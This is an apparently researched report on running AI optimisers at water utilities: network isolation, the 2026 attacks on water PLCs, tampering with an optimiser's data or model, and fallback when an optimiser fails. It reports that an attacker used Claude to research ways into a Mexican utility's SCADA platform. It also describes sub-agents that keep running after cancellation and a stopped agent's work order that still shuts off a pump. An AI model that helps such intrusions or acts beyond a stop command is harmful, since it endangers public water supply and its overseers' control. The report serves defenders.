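| Route to harm | Air gap | One-way gateway | Advisory-only use |
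|---|---|---|---|
| Entry through the optimiser's connection | Blocks remote entry, but malware can arrive on a USB drive | Blocks entry through that link | Takes away the optimiser's own commands, but leaves any network path behind it |
| Tampering with data or the model | Blocks remote tampering, but not a bad model file or a false reading from inside | Does not protect an optimiser outside the gateway | Turns a bad command into bad advice, which an operator may catch |
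| Direct attack on the control system | Blocks remote attack if it covers the whole control network | Does nothing about other connections | No effect |

A one-way gateway keeps intruders out of the control network, but it leaves the optimiser outside, where attackers can reach it more easily. This trade-off is usually worthwhile, because an attacker who tampers with the optimiser still has to get the bad advice past an operator and the interlocks.

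AI optimisers played no known part in any of the incidents below. The attackers targeted controllers, operators' screens and communications equipment. The incidents are evidence about exposed control systems, and are relevant to AI only indirectly, because they show how far a utility can trust the equipment around an optimiser.

### The 2026 attacks on US water utilities

Iran has targeted the United States with cyberattacks since war began on 28 February 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Seven US agencies describe one campaign in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA and others, 2026), published in April and updated on 22 July. Since at least March, the hackers had disrupted programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at water, energy and local government organisations. They reached PLCs that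 were open to the internet, copied the programs on them and altered some of those programs.

Some of the changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning to staff. The hackers also falsified values on operators' displays. At one site, the new program kept the equipment working normally but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases.

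A cruder wave of attacks began in late July. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes attackers who changed PLCs' network addresses and set new passwords, locking the utilities out. Operators could no longer monitor the equipment, and in some cases it stopped working. At least one organisation also found altered programs at several of its sites.

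The spring campaign is probably the more worrying of the two for anyone who relies on a screen, because altered safety logic can go unnoticed until the plant needs it. Locking operators out causes trouble at once, but they then know that something is wrong.

By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* later put the number of states at a dozen or more, citing unnamed sources. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces a count by the think tank CSIS, which lists 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one in Alabama.

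CISA gave the first federal figure in August, reporting that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July. The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) refers to utilities, but CISA counted exposed systems, and one utility can own several. A targeted system also does not always stop working. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so even if each of 100 targets belonged to a different one, attackers targeted about 0.2% of them that month. The share must have been much higher among utilities with an exposed controller.

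The attacks affected water supply in some places. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. CISA (2026) says the activity led to notices telling residents to boil their water, and to long periods of manual operation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in one city the attack hit PLCs that track water level, pressure, pumps and alarms, but the water supply continued as normal.

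According to the FBI and EPA, how much damage a utility suffered depended on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, which model it was, what it was connected to, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* credits plant staff with quickly isolating the affected systems and preventing major risks to public health.

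It is less certain who carried out the July wave than who carried out the spring campaign. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) noted on 12 August that the US government had not officially named anyone. CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, claimed responsibility. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* argues that the pattern of behaviour points to Iran, but adds that Iranian groups tend to exaggerate what they have done. According to Tom's Hardware, President Trump rejected the idea that Iran was responsible and told a reporter, "I think Minnesota is behind it."

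The newest research on CyberAv3ngers comes from Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on 30 November, finds that the group has moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls, and that it also targeted organisations in the UK. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), a summary of the research, says the attackers spent 18 months building up more than 65 rented servers loaded with commercial engineering software. They needed no custom malware, and their traffic could pass for an engineer's ordinary work.

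None of the usual precautions around an optimiser would have stopped these attacks. A one-way gateway on the historian does not protect a pumping station whose PLC has its own modem, and keeping the optimiser advisory-only does not stop an attacker who commands the PLC directly. A true air gap around the whole control network, or a private network that the attackers could not reach, would have blocked remote access.

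The spring campaign also shows a weakness in bounded control. If the PLC holds the limits on an optimiser's setpoints, an attacker who rewrites the PLC's program can delete the limits, the watchdog timer and the alarms together. The most important limits therefore belong in hardware that nobody can reprogram over a network, such as the hypothetical reservoir's float switch. An advisory design has a similar weakness, because an operator who checks the optimiser's advice against a falsified display may find that the two match.

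### Earlier attacks

The 2026 attacks resemble one at Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, on 25 November 2023. Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* relays reports that people claiming to belong to the same group shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line. Staff switched to manual control, and the town kept its water. US agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices in the wider campaign. *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) explains that the devices were open to the internet and still had their default passwords. Changing the passwords and removing the direct internet connection would probably have kept this attacker out.

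In December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours. They had broken into the office networks of three electricity distributors and spent months there before using remote access to take over operators' controls and open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. Staff restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

A one-way gateway between the offices and the control network would have closed the path those attackers used, provided no other two-way link remained. Advisory-only use would not have helped, because an intruder who controls an operator's computer can type a setpoint or press an approve button, and the log will show the operator's name. Interlocks are also a poor defence, because opening a breaker is a normal command that the equipment should usually carry out.

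On 29 December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar sites in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. They got in through internet-facing security equipment, then damaged devices that link the sites to the grid's control centres. The control centres lost contact with the sites, but the sites kept generating because their local controllers did not need instructions from outside. At the heating plant, security software stopped the attackers from wiping computers, and the heat stayed on.

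The Polish case shows the risk of relying on a firewall as the only barrier, because the attackers got in through the equipment that was supposed to protect the sites. A one-way gateway would have closed that route, but it would also have blocked the grid operator's instructions, which those sites needed.

Stuxnet is the standard example of malware crossing an air gap. Researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had reached the PLCs that ran uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It probably got into the isolated site on portable media. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators' screens showed normal values, and outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 of them. It infected many other computers worldwide but did not disrupt the industrial equipment connected to them, because it was designed to act only on one particular arrangement of machines.

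Natanz was not a utility, and nobody lost water or power. The attack took years of preparation, detailed knowledge of the site and, by most accounts, the resources of at least one government. By contrast, in July 2026 Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described small utilities with exposed controllers and default passwords as "very low-hanging fruit". An air gap doesn't make an attack impossible, but it keeps out attackers who are only looking for an easy target.

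The incident at the waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, is often listed as an attack, but it may not have been one. In February 2021, an operator saw the cursor move and the setpoint for sodium hydroxide rise from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator changed it back at once. Officials blamed an outsider with remote access and said that other checks would have caught the change before the water reached customers. In 2023, a former city manager said that an employee had probably caused it by mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion.

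Whoever moved the cursor, the setpoint jumped to a value that no waterworks would use. A fixed maximum in the PLC would have rejected it, whether it came from an intruder, an employee's mistake or an optimiser. Attackers do sometimes target chemical doses. CSIS lists an April 2020 cyberattack intended to poison Israel's water supply by raising chlorine levels.

### Tampering with the optimiser's data or model

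Suppose someone breaks into the replica historian outside the reservoir's one-way gateway. The true volume is 2,000 m³, but the intruder changes the copy to 3,500 m³, and the optimiser recommends waiting three hours before pumping. The drifting sensor caused the same bad advice, but this case is much less dangerous because the intruder can't reach back through the gateway. The SCADA screen still shows 2,000 m³, so the operator can check the advice against the true volume. The PLC also reads the true level and starts the pump automatically unless the operator intervenes.

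If the intruder instead falsifies the tank level inside the control network, the utility has the same problem as with the drifting sensor, and only the float switch, the flow meters or someone looking into the tank would reveal that the display is wrong. Where the tampering happens therefore matters more than whether the optimiser can detect it.

False data from outside usually does less harm if it affects only costs. An attacker who corrupts the electricity prices could make the optimiser schedule all twelve hours of pumping by day. The bill would rise from €360 to at most €600, but the schedule would still keep 2,000 m³ in reserve, because that limit does not depend on the price. A false demand forecast is more serious. If the forecast is 250 m³ an hour but the town uses 500, the optimiser will calculate that the water above the reserve will last twice as long as it does.

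In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed in simulations that an attacker who knew a power grid's layout and controlled enough meters could make false readings agree with one another, so that they passed the usual software check for bad data. The program they tested estimates the state of the grid and is not an optimiser, but an optimiser that relied on those estimates would inherit the error. An attacker could defeat a balance check at a reservoir in the same way by changing the readings from both the flow meters and the level sensor.

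Learned controllers can also be sensitive to small changes in their inputs. In 2017, Sandy Huang and colleagues made changes that a person would hardly notice to the images fed to neural networks playing Atari games, and the networks played much worse. This result may not carry over to a pump optimiser, which reads a few dozen slow measurements rather than thousands of pixels, leaving an attacker less room to hide a change. Still, it suggests that an optimiser's good record with genuine data is weak evidence of how it would respond to falsified data.

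Tampering with the model itself would be harder to detect. Checking the file's hash doesn't help if someone altered the model before the vendor computed the hash. Running the new model on last month's data would reveal one that performs badly in general, but if that month had no storm, the test might miss a model that performs badly only in storms.

An air gap offers little protection here, because staff would themselves carry the altered model across it. Advisory-only use helps if the operator notices the bad advice, but experiments suggest that people often don't. Fixed limits help even when nobody notices. If the model recommends half the necessary coagulant, a PLC that enforces a higher minimum will prevent that dose from being applied. Trying the model at one plant first also helps, although the trial might miss a fault that appears only in storms.

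### Forgotten connections

Critics of air gaps say that many systems described as isolated are still connected to outside networks. The July attacks support this. CISA warned that the attackers' targets included cellular modems which operators, vendors or contractors had installed and utilities may never have documented. It advised even organisations with mature security programmes to check their external connections.

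A cellular modem is easy to overlook. A contractor may install one at a remote pumping station to avoid driving there, and it may still work years after the contractor has left. Its internet address belongs to the mobile phone company, so a scan of the utility's own addresses doesn't find it. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, reports that many of the PLCs in the July attacks were connected directly to such modems, with no firewall between them and the internet. The FBI and EPA add that third parties had set up similar networks for several victims, so an attacker who got into one could use the same method on others.

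Inspection figures suggest that hidden links used to be very common. Sean McGurk, who ran the US government's cyber-security operations centre, told Congress in 2011 that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, inspectors had never found a control network fully separate from the office network. They found 11 direct connections on average. Dragos reported undisclosed or uncontrolled external connections in 53% of its customer assessments in 2022, down from 70% the year before.

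These figures are high enough that a utility shouldn't trust its own air gap until someone has looked for connections that bypass it. They don't show how many claimed air gaps are false, because neither sample consists of sites that claimed to have one, and companies that ask for an assessment may differ from those that don't. A link to an office network is also less dangerous than a PLC on the open internet.

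Isolation is harder to maintain across many sites. If each remote station has a 2% chance of containing a forgotten modem, a utility with 20 stations has a 33% chance of having at least one, and a utility with 50 has a 64% chance. One modem is enough for an attacker to reach that station, and possibly to move further into the network.

An engineer can find many of these links without special tools. A modem usually has an antenna and a SIM card that somebody pays for, so phone bills and vendors' contracts are good places to start. The engineer then visits each station, opens the cabinets and traces every cable that leaves them. This takes time that small utilities may not have. One local official told Tom's Hardware that upgrades are very costly for a very small municipality. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports growing support for giving utilities more money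 and stricter oversight.

Adding an optimiser can make forgotten network connections more or less of a problem. If a vendor installs a modem to maintain the optimiser, that is another connection the utility may forget. But planning the installation also gives the utility a reason to draw an accurate map of its network, which it may not have had for years.

### Attackers with AI tools

Specialised industrial equipment used to have some protection because few hackers understood it, but AI has removed much of that protection. In August 2026, five US agencies, including the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which describes attackers using AI to write scripts against a widely used family of controllers. The agencies say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time such work requires. They think the attackers were mostly exploring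 targets and preparing for later disruption.

The attackers disguised their scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. An optimiser that reads directly from the PLCs produces the same kind of traffic, and security staff may learn to ignore it. If the utility instead exports its data from the historian, no outside computer has a legitimate reason to query a PLC, so a query from one will stand out.

*How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) cites Dragos's account of an attacker who broke into the office network of the water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico in January. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to investigate the network. Claude helped to identify an industrial gateway and a SCADA management platform, and then researched ways to get into it. The target was again the control system rather than an optimiser.

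The specialists Alspach interviewed largely agree on the direction of change. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security says working out an attack on an obscure system with a language model takes "$3 and three minutes", presumably a figure of speech. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official now at Finite State, mainly expects more of the ordinary attacks, at greater speed. If McConnell is right, basic measures such as removing exposed PLCs and changing passwords will still stop most attackers. But if rare equipment is now worth attacking too, a utility can no longer count on being too small or too unusual to interest anyone.

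Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers. Wieczorek points out that a utility with one of only 12 systems of its kind in the world could never buy security software made for that system, but AI could now adapt protections to it. Someone at the utility still has to decide whether installing them is worth the risk of interrupting the process.

### Isolation or faster patching

Faster attackers could be a reason to connect a plant, so that it gets security fixes sooner, or to isolate it, so that attackers can't reach it. The earlier exposure figures, three days for a connected plant and about 48 for an isolated one with quarterly updates, were based on the assumption that attackers could use a flaw as soon as its fix appeared. In practice they need time to study the fix and build a working attack. The table shows how long, on average, attackers have a working attack before the plant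 installs the fix.

| Plant | If attackers need 30 days | If attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Connected, fixed after 3 days | 0 days | 2 days |
| Isolated, with quarterly updates | 22 days | 47 days |
| Isolated, with urgent fixes carried in within 7 days | 0 days | 6 days |

Prompt patching fully protects the connected plant against this kind of flaw if attackers are slow to exploit it. If they need only a day, even a well-run connected plant is vulnerable for two days per flaw. For the isolated plant with quarterly updates, isolation then has to cut the daily chance of a successful attack by a factor of more than 23, up from sixteen. A factor of three is enough if staff carry in urgent fixes within a week.

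On these assumptions, faster attackers strengthen the case for isolation, because patching no longer keeps defenders ahead of them. They also make it look reckless to update only quarterly at any isolated plant that might have a forgotten modem. The five agencies recommend patching controllers, keeping them off the internet, and using one-way gateways for historian data where appropriate.

Patching would have done little about the July attacks. The public warnings describe exposed devices with weak or missing passwords, and an attacker who can log in doesn't need a software flaw. Taking those PLCs off the internet would have stopped the attacks the same day.

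Some equipment is hard to patch or isolate. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, that some decades-old systems can't be cut off from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. A utility with such a system can put a firewall in front of the old controller and allow only the few connections it needs. It should be slow to allow one for an optimiser. If it wants the savings an optimiser offers, it can feed an advisory one with data from the historian, without connecting it to the old controller.

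## Whether service continues when the optimiser fails

A utility may switch off its optimiser if it suspects an intrusion, or lose it to a crash or a cancelled contract. Supporters of advisory-only use expect little harm from such a loss, because the optimiser never controlled the equipment. They are right about a sudden, visible stop at the hypothetical reservoir, where the PLC keeps running the pump by its fixed rule and the utility loses €120 a day. The claim is weaker when nobody notices the failure, or when the utility has changed its equipment, settings or staffing to suit the advice.

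### Who notices and what takes over

| Failure | Who notices | What takes over | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optimiser visibly stops | The operator, when the advice expires | The PLC's fixed rule, or a written dosing table | Minutes |
| Its accuracy slowly declines | An engineer who compares forecasts with results | Nothing, until someone decides to stop using the advice | Weeks or months |
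| It gives confident wrong advice | An attentive operator, or a separate alarm | An interlock if there is one, then the operator | An hour for the reservoir's float switch; one to three days if only a bacteria test shows the error |
| The vendor withdraws it | Managers, if the contract requires notice | Conventional settings, permanently | At once, or after the notice period |
| Staff switch it off after an attack | Security staff | Conventional automation if they still trust it, otherwise manual operation | Minutes to hours, and then perhaps for weeks |

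Switching off the optimiser does not undo advice that operators have already followed. If it recommended too little chlorine on Monday and staff stop using it on Tuesday, the low setpoint stays in the PLC until someone changes it. CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to maintain a known good state they can return to. For a waterworks, that should include a list of setpoints engineers have approved for running without the optimiser.

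A vendor can also replace the model while the service continues. If the optimiser runs in the cloud, staff may notice only a slight change in its advice. CISA and its partners say vendors should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and suggest asking whether the product can run on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud. An on-site copy could keep running if the vendor went bankrupt, but nobody would retrain it, so its advice would gradually get worse.

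After an attack, staff may have to switch off systems that still work. Water Online's *From Compliance To Resilience* reports that American Water, which serves about 14 million people, took its customer systems offline in October 2024 after discovering unauthorised access to its networks. A few weeks earlier, the water treatment plant in Arkansas City, Kansas, had switched to manual operation after a cyber incident, and the town's water supply continued. An optimiser would be among the easier systems to give up, but staff may have to distrust SCADA at the same time.

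### Detecting a slow decline

Flow meters show each day how far the previous day's demand forecast was wrong. One day's error says little, because hot weather or a burst main can upset any forecast. An average over many days reveals a much smaller bias, and engineers can set an alarm on it:

$$\text{alarm limit} = \frac{3\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

*σ* is the normal day-to-day spread of the error and *n* is the number of days in the average. If *σ* is 4% of demand, the limit is 12% for a single day but 2.2% for a 30-day average. Suppose new housing makes the forecast fall short of demand by an extra percentage point each month. The 30-day average crosses its limit during the third month, when the forecast is less than 3% too low. That shortfall is about 320 m³ a day, or a sixth of the reservoir's reserve, and the PLC would still start the pump at 2,000 m³, so drift at the reservoir costs money well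 before it threatens supply.

The formula assumes that each day's error is independent of the last. But a heatwave can make forecasts wrong for a week, so a real alarm would need a wider limit and would sound later.

Drift in a dosing model is harder to find. Once the operator applies the recommended dose, nobody sees what a different dose would have done. A dose that is too low leaves the treated water cloudy, but one slightly too high could go unnoticed for years. A weekly jar test would give engineers an independent figure to compare with the advice and keep operators in practice.

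If a sensor has drifted, retraining a model on its readings can hide the fault, because the model learns to treat those readings as normal and its measured error falls. Engineers can guard against this by keeping a frozen copy of the last approved model and checking both versions against a separate instrument. Reverting to the frozen copy helps only if the fault is in the newer model. If the plant itself has changed, the older model will probably be worse.

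### Spare capacity and settings

An optimiser can become essential without controlling a pump. Suppose hot weather raises a town's demand to 1,300 m³ an hour for ten hours. Its pump delivers only 1,000 m³ an hour, so the reservoir loses 3,000 m³. Using the weather forecast, the optimiser recommends filling the reservoir to 6,000 m³ beforehand, which leaves 3,000 m³ at the end of the day. After two such summers, managers cancel their plan to buy a second pump, and the town then relies on the optimiser's recommendations to meet demand on hot days.

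Then the optimiser fails during a heatwave. The PLC's fixed rule is set to keep the volume between 2,000 and 4,000 m³. If the volume is 2,000 m³ when demand rises, the reservoir will be empty in less than seven hours, even with the pump running continuously. The float switch cannot help because the pump is already on. The fallback works as designed but is unsafe because the utility no longer has the capacity it depends on.

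Operators could manage the hot day without an optimiser. If they raised the start volume to 5,000 m³ and the stop volume to 6,000 m³ the evening before, the reservoir would begin the day with at least 5,000 m³ and end it with at least 2,000 m³. This requires a rule written down while the optimiser still works and someone to check the weather forecast. CISA and its partners recommend an inventory of AI components and of other components that rely on them. The utility should add to that inventory any purchase it cancelled because of the optimiser.

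Operators can come to depend on the optimiser's settings in the same way. After two years of advice, an operator who used to choose a dose from a table may be using much lower doses that vary with temperature, pH and conductivity. If the optimiser stops, the operator can keep the last dose, which may become unsuitable as the water changes, or return to a table that nobody has updated.

Returning to the old settings also uses more chemical. Pima County cut its disinfectant feed rate by 49% on an optimiser's advice. If a plant made the same cut and held 30 days' stock at the new rate, that stock would last about 15 days at the old one. Engineers can reduce the risk of running out by using the optimiser's records to write a new, simpler dosing table every few months, testing it, and ordering enough stock to follow it.

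### The loss of manual skill

CISA and its partners list the loss of manual skills among the risks of AI but give no measurements. The best-known evidence comes from aviation and medicine.

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were usually automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Waterworks operators may likewise remember how to enter a dose but struggle to work out what it should be, because typing in an optimiser's recommendations gives them practice only at entering it.

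The medical evidence concerns AI that only advises. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too. Still, the result is a warning that people can become less skilled at working without AI even if they make every decision themselves.

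A smaller body of research uses simulated industrial plants. For *Counteracting skill decay* (2014), Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank trained people to start up a simulated wastewater plant. Their skill declined within weeks without practice, and refresher sessions reduced the loss. The participants were not experienced operators, who would probably forget more slowly.

Retirements are also taking undocumented operating knowledge out of utilities, according to Water Online's *From AI Ambition To Execution*, which proposes using AI to keep it accessible. Water Online's *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?* argues for preserving experienced operators' judgement while keeping the operator in command. AI could slow the loss of skill in a utility whose best staff are about to retire. But if the only record of their knowledge is in an AI tool, staff lose access to it when the tool fails, so the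 utility needs a copy that people can read without the tool.

### Manual operation beyond 48 hours

SANS (2026), a cyber-security training organisation, asked about manual operation in its ninth annual industrial-control security survey. According to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026), the question was whether critical operations could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours, without central control through SCADA or a distributed control system. Of the 696 practitioners surveyed, 15% said their operations were fully capable of this, 34% said partially capable and 40% did not know. The other 11% presumably said no or did not answer.

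The survey covers industry in general, not only water and power. If its respondents were a random sample, the 15% would be accurate to within about three percentage points, but people who choose to answer a security survey may not be typical. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that seven security vendors sponsored the survey and that several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. The large "don't know" group is probably the most useful result, because it suggests that many sites have never tried running by hand.

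The 15% figure matters for the worst case, in which an attack makes staff distrust both the optimiser and the control system. It is not an estimate of how many plants could keep operating after losing only an optimiser, which is much easier to handle because SCADA and the PLCs can keep working.

Two days is a hard test because of the staff it requires. Suppose a utility has 20 pumping stations like the one at the reservoir, each with three starts and three stops a day. If the PLCs still work, staff might inspect each station twice a day, which takes about 13 hours of work at 20 minutes a visit, including the drive. If staff cannot trust the PLCs, they have to switch every pump by hand, which takes 40 hours of work a day, spread across day and night. A utility might manage that for one day with overtime, but by the third day it needs five extra people.

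Senior executives were more optimistic in a separate survey. Zorz reports that 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems if the company's whole IT network were compromised, and the other 62% expected to continue for a time on manual controls. They were answering an easier question, though, because a company can lose office IT without losing SCADA. Hinton adds that SANS does not report how many executives replied.

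SANS also asked practitioners what would happen if their main automation vendor disappeared. According to Hinton, 10% could operate indefinitely and 58% would shut down or be unable to operate within a year. The question is mainly about the supplier of controllers and control software, but it applies to an optimiser if the same company supplies both. Rockwell Automation, for example, sells PLCs as well as the AI that Eastern Municipal tested.

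### Stopping an agent that has already queued work

An AI agent can file work orders, send messages and change schedules, so stopping it takes more than closing a screen. Gleb Tsipursky's November 2026 guest column in Water Online, *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, starts with Charlotte Water, whose director, Angela Charles, had told an industry conference that employees worry about AI while managers look for useful applications. The utility responded with an AI framework that involves employees. Tsipursky thinks the framework's next test should be operational, and that a stop command must reach every task still waiting. Tsipursky's 2026 column for another industry, *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, calls for a cap on what an agent can do before a person signs off.

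An advisory-only agent can still cause a pump to be shut off, even after the agent has been stopped. Suppose an agent has no access to the PLC but can file maintenance requests. On Monday it predicts that a bearing will fail, files a work order to isolate the town's only pump on Wednesday morning, and messages a contractor. On Tuesday an engineer traces the prediction to a faulty vibration sensor and stops the agent. The work order is still in the maintenance system, so a crew isolates the pump on Wednesday. If the reservoir is at its reserve, the town has four hours of water left.

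Stopping an automated task may also take time. According to Hitachi's *Processing when task execution is stopped*, a manual for its automation software, a running task normally stops only when the current step has finished. A step that sends forty messages may therefore send all forty even if someone stops the task partway through.

Some agents also delegate work to other agents. AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026) warns that these sub-agents and their background programs frequently keep running after the screen shows the task as cancelled. It describes a five-step shutdown by the researchers Hema Raju Barri and Chandana Charitha Peddinti, in which staff would revoke authority across the whole tree of agents, cancel the main agent, cancel the sub-agents, block further writes to storage, and collect evidence that everything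 has ended. Revoking authority first makes sense for a utility because an agent whose account no longer works in the maintenance system can't file new work orders while staff track down the old ones.

Shutting down an optimiser cannot recall messages it has already sent. *“Canceled” Doesn’t Mean It Didn’t Happen* (Bartak, 2026) distinguishes cancelling a task from stopping its later steps, restoring what it changed, and compensating for what cannot be reversed. The table applies these distinctions to a utility.

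| What the agent has done | What staff still have to do |
|---|---|
| Queued a work order that no crew has received | Cancel it, and check that the maintenance system shows it as cancelled |
| Sent a work order to a crew | Telephone the crew, and confirm that the pump is in service |
| Sent a message to a contractor | Send a correction |
| Possibly sent a message before it stopped | Check with the mail service, and block any automatic resend |
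| Changed the staff rota | Restore the old rota only if nobody has edited it since |

The last row is based on Bartak's warning that restoring an old version can erase someone else's later work. For example, a supervisor may have changed Wednesday's shift for an unrelated reason after the agent edited the rota.

A utility can avoid most of this work by holding the agent's output in a queue that the agent does not control. The queue could hold routine messages for ten minutes, and any work order that takes equipment out of service until a person releases it. Whoever stops the agent would then also empty the queue.

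### Testing the plant without the optimiser

A utility can test directly whether it depends on its optimiser by running without it. Engineers could hide the recommendations from operators for one day a month while the optimiser keeps calculating, then compare its advice with what the operators did. Once that goes well, they could extend the test to more than 48 hours and include a weekend, a night shift and a day of high demand. Before each test, a supervisor should set a limit at which it will end early. For the reservoir, this could be 1,800 m³, because the PLC should already have started the pump at 2,000 m³.

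| Measure | What to record | A result that shows harmful dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Lowest reservoir volume and lowest mains pressure | The volume falls below the reserve |
| Water quality | Turbidity, and chlorine concentration multiplied by contact time | Quality is worse than on comparable days with advice, even if it is still legal |
| Staff workload | Overtime, setpoint changes and alarms left waiting | The shift needs people it does not normally have |
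| Cost | Electricity and chemicals | The utility could not afford the extra cost for a month |

Twelve successful test days would not prove that the plant is safe without the optimiser. If the chance of a shortage were 22% on each test day, the utility would still have about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in twelve days. The lowest volume on each day is more informative than a pass or fail, because it shows how close the reservoir came to a shortage. The tests also reveal problems such as an out-of-date dosing table or a valve that nobody can turn. Twelve test days a year cost €1,440 in lost savings at the reservoir, plus staff time.

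In a separate exercise, engineers test restoration by rebuilding the system on spare computers from an offline backup of the approved model, its settings and the PLC programs. They time the work, then run the restored model on last month's data. Its recommendations should match the logged ones, and any difference means the backup is incomplete or someone has changed the live system.

Companies often underestimate how long restoration takes. SANS (2025) found that nearly one in five incidents took more than a month to resolve. In the 2026 survey, 27% of practitioners believed they could restore their most critical facility within a day. The share was 46% among organisations that test their plans at least annually and include control systems in their continuity planning. Hinton notes that these are estimates and cites research by the data-security company Cohesity, which found that real recoveries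 take about twice as long as planned.

Operators can also use the tests to set thresholds for returning to fallback control in normal use. CISA and its partners leave these thresholds to each operator. For the reservoir, engineers could stop using the advice when the 30-day forecast error passes its limit. For a dosing model, they might stop when the advice differs from the jar test by more than 15% two weeks in a row. An engineer should find the cause before anyone turns the advice back on.

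The cooling trials by Luo and colleagues were much like a series of fallback tests, because the conventional controller ran each site on about 45 separate days. Engineers had tuned that controller beforehand, so a waterworks that last adjusted its fallback five years ago should expect a worse result from its first test.

In 2023, SANS found that 56% of industrial organisations had a documented plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident, and had exercised it. This is consistent with the 15% in 2026, because a company can rehearse a plan for a few hours without being able to sustain it for two days. The 2026 survey found that 29% test their resilience plans at least once a year and 16% have never formally tested them. Zorz reports that security leaders require enterprise IT security staff to attend 83% of their control-system exercises, but require plant managers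 and frontline operators to attend only 58%. The operators on shift are the people who most need to take part in a test without the optimiser.
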